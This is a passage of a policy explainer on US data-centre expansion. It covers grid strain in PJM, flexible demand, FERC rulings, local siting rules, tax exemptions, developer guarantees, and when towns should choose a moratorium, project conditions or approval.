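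The other problem is location. Johnson and colleagues estimate that if data centres are built at the sites developers have announced for 2030, the region including Virginia would get about 13 GW of new data-centre load, although the best arrangement would put less than 4 GW there. Without new power plants, data centres in that region would have to cut back in more than 550 hours a year. Two of the three researchers work for the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, and many utilities earn a return on what they build. The researchers also assume that no region has spare capacity beyond its required reserve, which is pessimistic for some places but reasonable for PJM.

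Most large data centres could stop drawing grid power by running their backup diesel generators. If a 100 MW site replaced 0.25% of its yearly energy this way, the generators would emit about 14 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel, much of it in heatwaves. Batteries would avoid these emissions, but the longest cuts in grid use would require large ones.

Flexible data centres may save money even where some new power plants are still needed. A later Duke University study estimated that this flexibility could save customers up to $150 billion in total, according to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*. The study used simplified scenarios, and its researchers said future work should use more realistic ones, according to the university's Nicholas Institute (2026).

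US rules for such arrangements are still changing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, has approved a service without guaranteed constant power for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, a central US grid, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large customers that had no matching new generation, saying the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM then proposed to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

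### Land, taxes and guarantees

Siting rules can be so strict that they amount to a ban. Stateside reported that a Missouri bill would keep hyperscale data centres off farmland, require setbacks of 500 feet and bar construction within five miles of state waters. The last rule alone could exclude most sites, depending on how the state defined its waters.

Ending a tax exemption can also stop more building than intended. If most of Virginia's data-centre investment depended on its exemption, as the state's audit commission estimated, repeal would deter more construction than a one-year pause, and for longer. A state could instead keep the exemption and attach conditions. One Virginia bill would have limited the exemption to data centres with emission-free backup generators, according to MultiState (2026).

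Voters in Perry, Ohio, took a similar approach in November by requiring financial guarantees from developers in exchange for tax incentives, Hunter reports. A guarantee is usually a bond or a bank's promise to pay. If the developer breaks its commitments, the town can claim the money without suing a company that may have none left. Perry's rule does not bind developers that do not want incentives. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters instead required a public vote on any project above $450 million at a former car factory.

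In a community agreement, a developer promises a town or residents' group money, jobs or limits on its operations. The agreement binds the developer if it names amounts, dates and penalties, and it should also bind later owners of the site. Facilities Dive reports that New York's unsigned data-centre bill would require large new data centres to fund community benefits, including infrastructure, home energy upgrades and water protection.

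### Why a pause may still be needed

Rules take time to write, and a moratorium can keep data centres from signing contracts on the old terms in the meantime. AEP Ohio applied for its tariff in May 2024. The regulator adopted it 14 months later (PUCO 2025) and at the same time ordered the utility to lift its moratorium on new connections. Before the tariff, AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW, or 68% of the capacity that data centres have under contract, and those customers are exempt for now. Without the moratorium, more of the 30,000 MW might have signed on the old terms.

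Siting decisions are harder to reverse than rate decisions. A regulator can later change the rates that existing customers pay, and AEP Ohio's exemption is under review, but a town cannot move a finished building farther from people's homes. Before approval, the developer also has a reason to offer quieter fans or a water recycling plant, and the town loses that bargaining power once it approves the project.

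Developers know this and may apply before new rules arrive. In Lordstown, Ohio, one submitted plans days before the village banned data centres. Law360's *Ohio Justices Say Moratorium Ends Data Center Site Plan* reported that the state's Supreme Court unanimously refused to make the village consider the plans. Submitting plans early might have worked under Georgia's rules on vested rights.

### Why conditions may be enough

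Officials can refuse a bad project without a moratorium if the developer needs a rezoning or special permit. They can set limits on water, noise and generators for that project and reject it if the developer will not accept them. Fairfax County wrote its data-centre rules without a moratorium, which Virginia's local governments cannot impose.

Conditions also avoid delaying projects that a community wants, such as the one at the closed paper mill in Jay, Maine. They can address harms that a local pause cannot, because a utility's tariff applies across its whole service area and a developer cannot avoid it by moving to the next town.

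Project-by-project conditions have two weaknesses. If the zoning code already allows data centres on a site, officials generally have to approve any plan that meets the code, and cannot add conditions. A small town may also lack the staff to check a developer's studies, unless it charges the developer for independent consultants.

### Choosing between a pause, conditions and approval

1. Check whether binding rules already cover peak-day water use, night-time noise, emissions from on-site power and payment for new lines. If they do and the project meets them, approve it. Spare water and grid capacity, a reused industrial site and a signed contract with the utility all strengthen the case.
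2. If a rule is missing, find out whether the project needs something that officials are free to refuse, such as a rezoning, tax incentive or water contract. If it does, and they have the expertise to set limits before they must decide, impose conditions. Refuse the project if it cannot meet them.
3. Pause if officials cannot refuse the project or cannot finish the rules in time, and if state law allows a pause. The case is strongest when several applications arrive together, the water utility has not calculated its spare capacity, or developers are about to gain rights under the old rules. Name the missing rules and set an end date.
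4. If the main harm is higher electricity bills across a region, take the case to the state regulator, because a town's pause will barely affect them. A pause on new grid connections makes sense while the regulator is considering a tariff, provided it ends when the tariff takes effect.
5. If no developer has applied, start writing the rules now. A pause is worth adding only if an application could arrive before they are ready.
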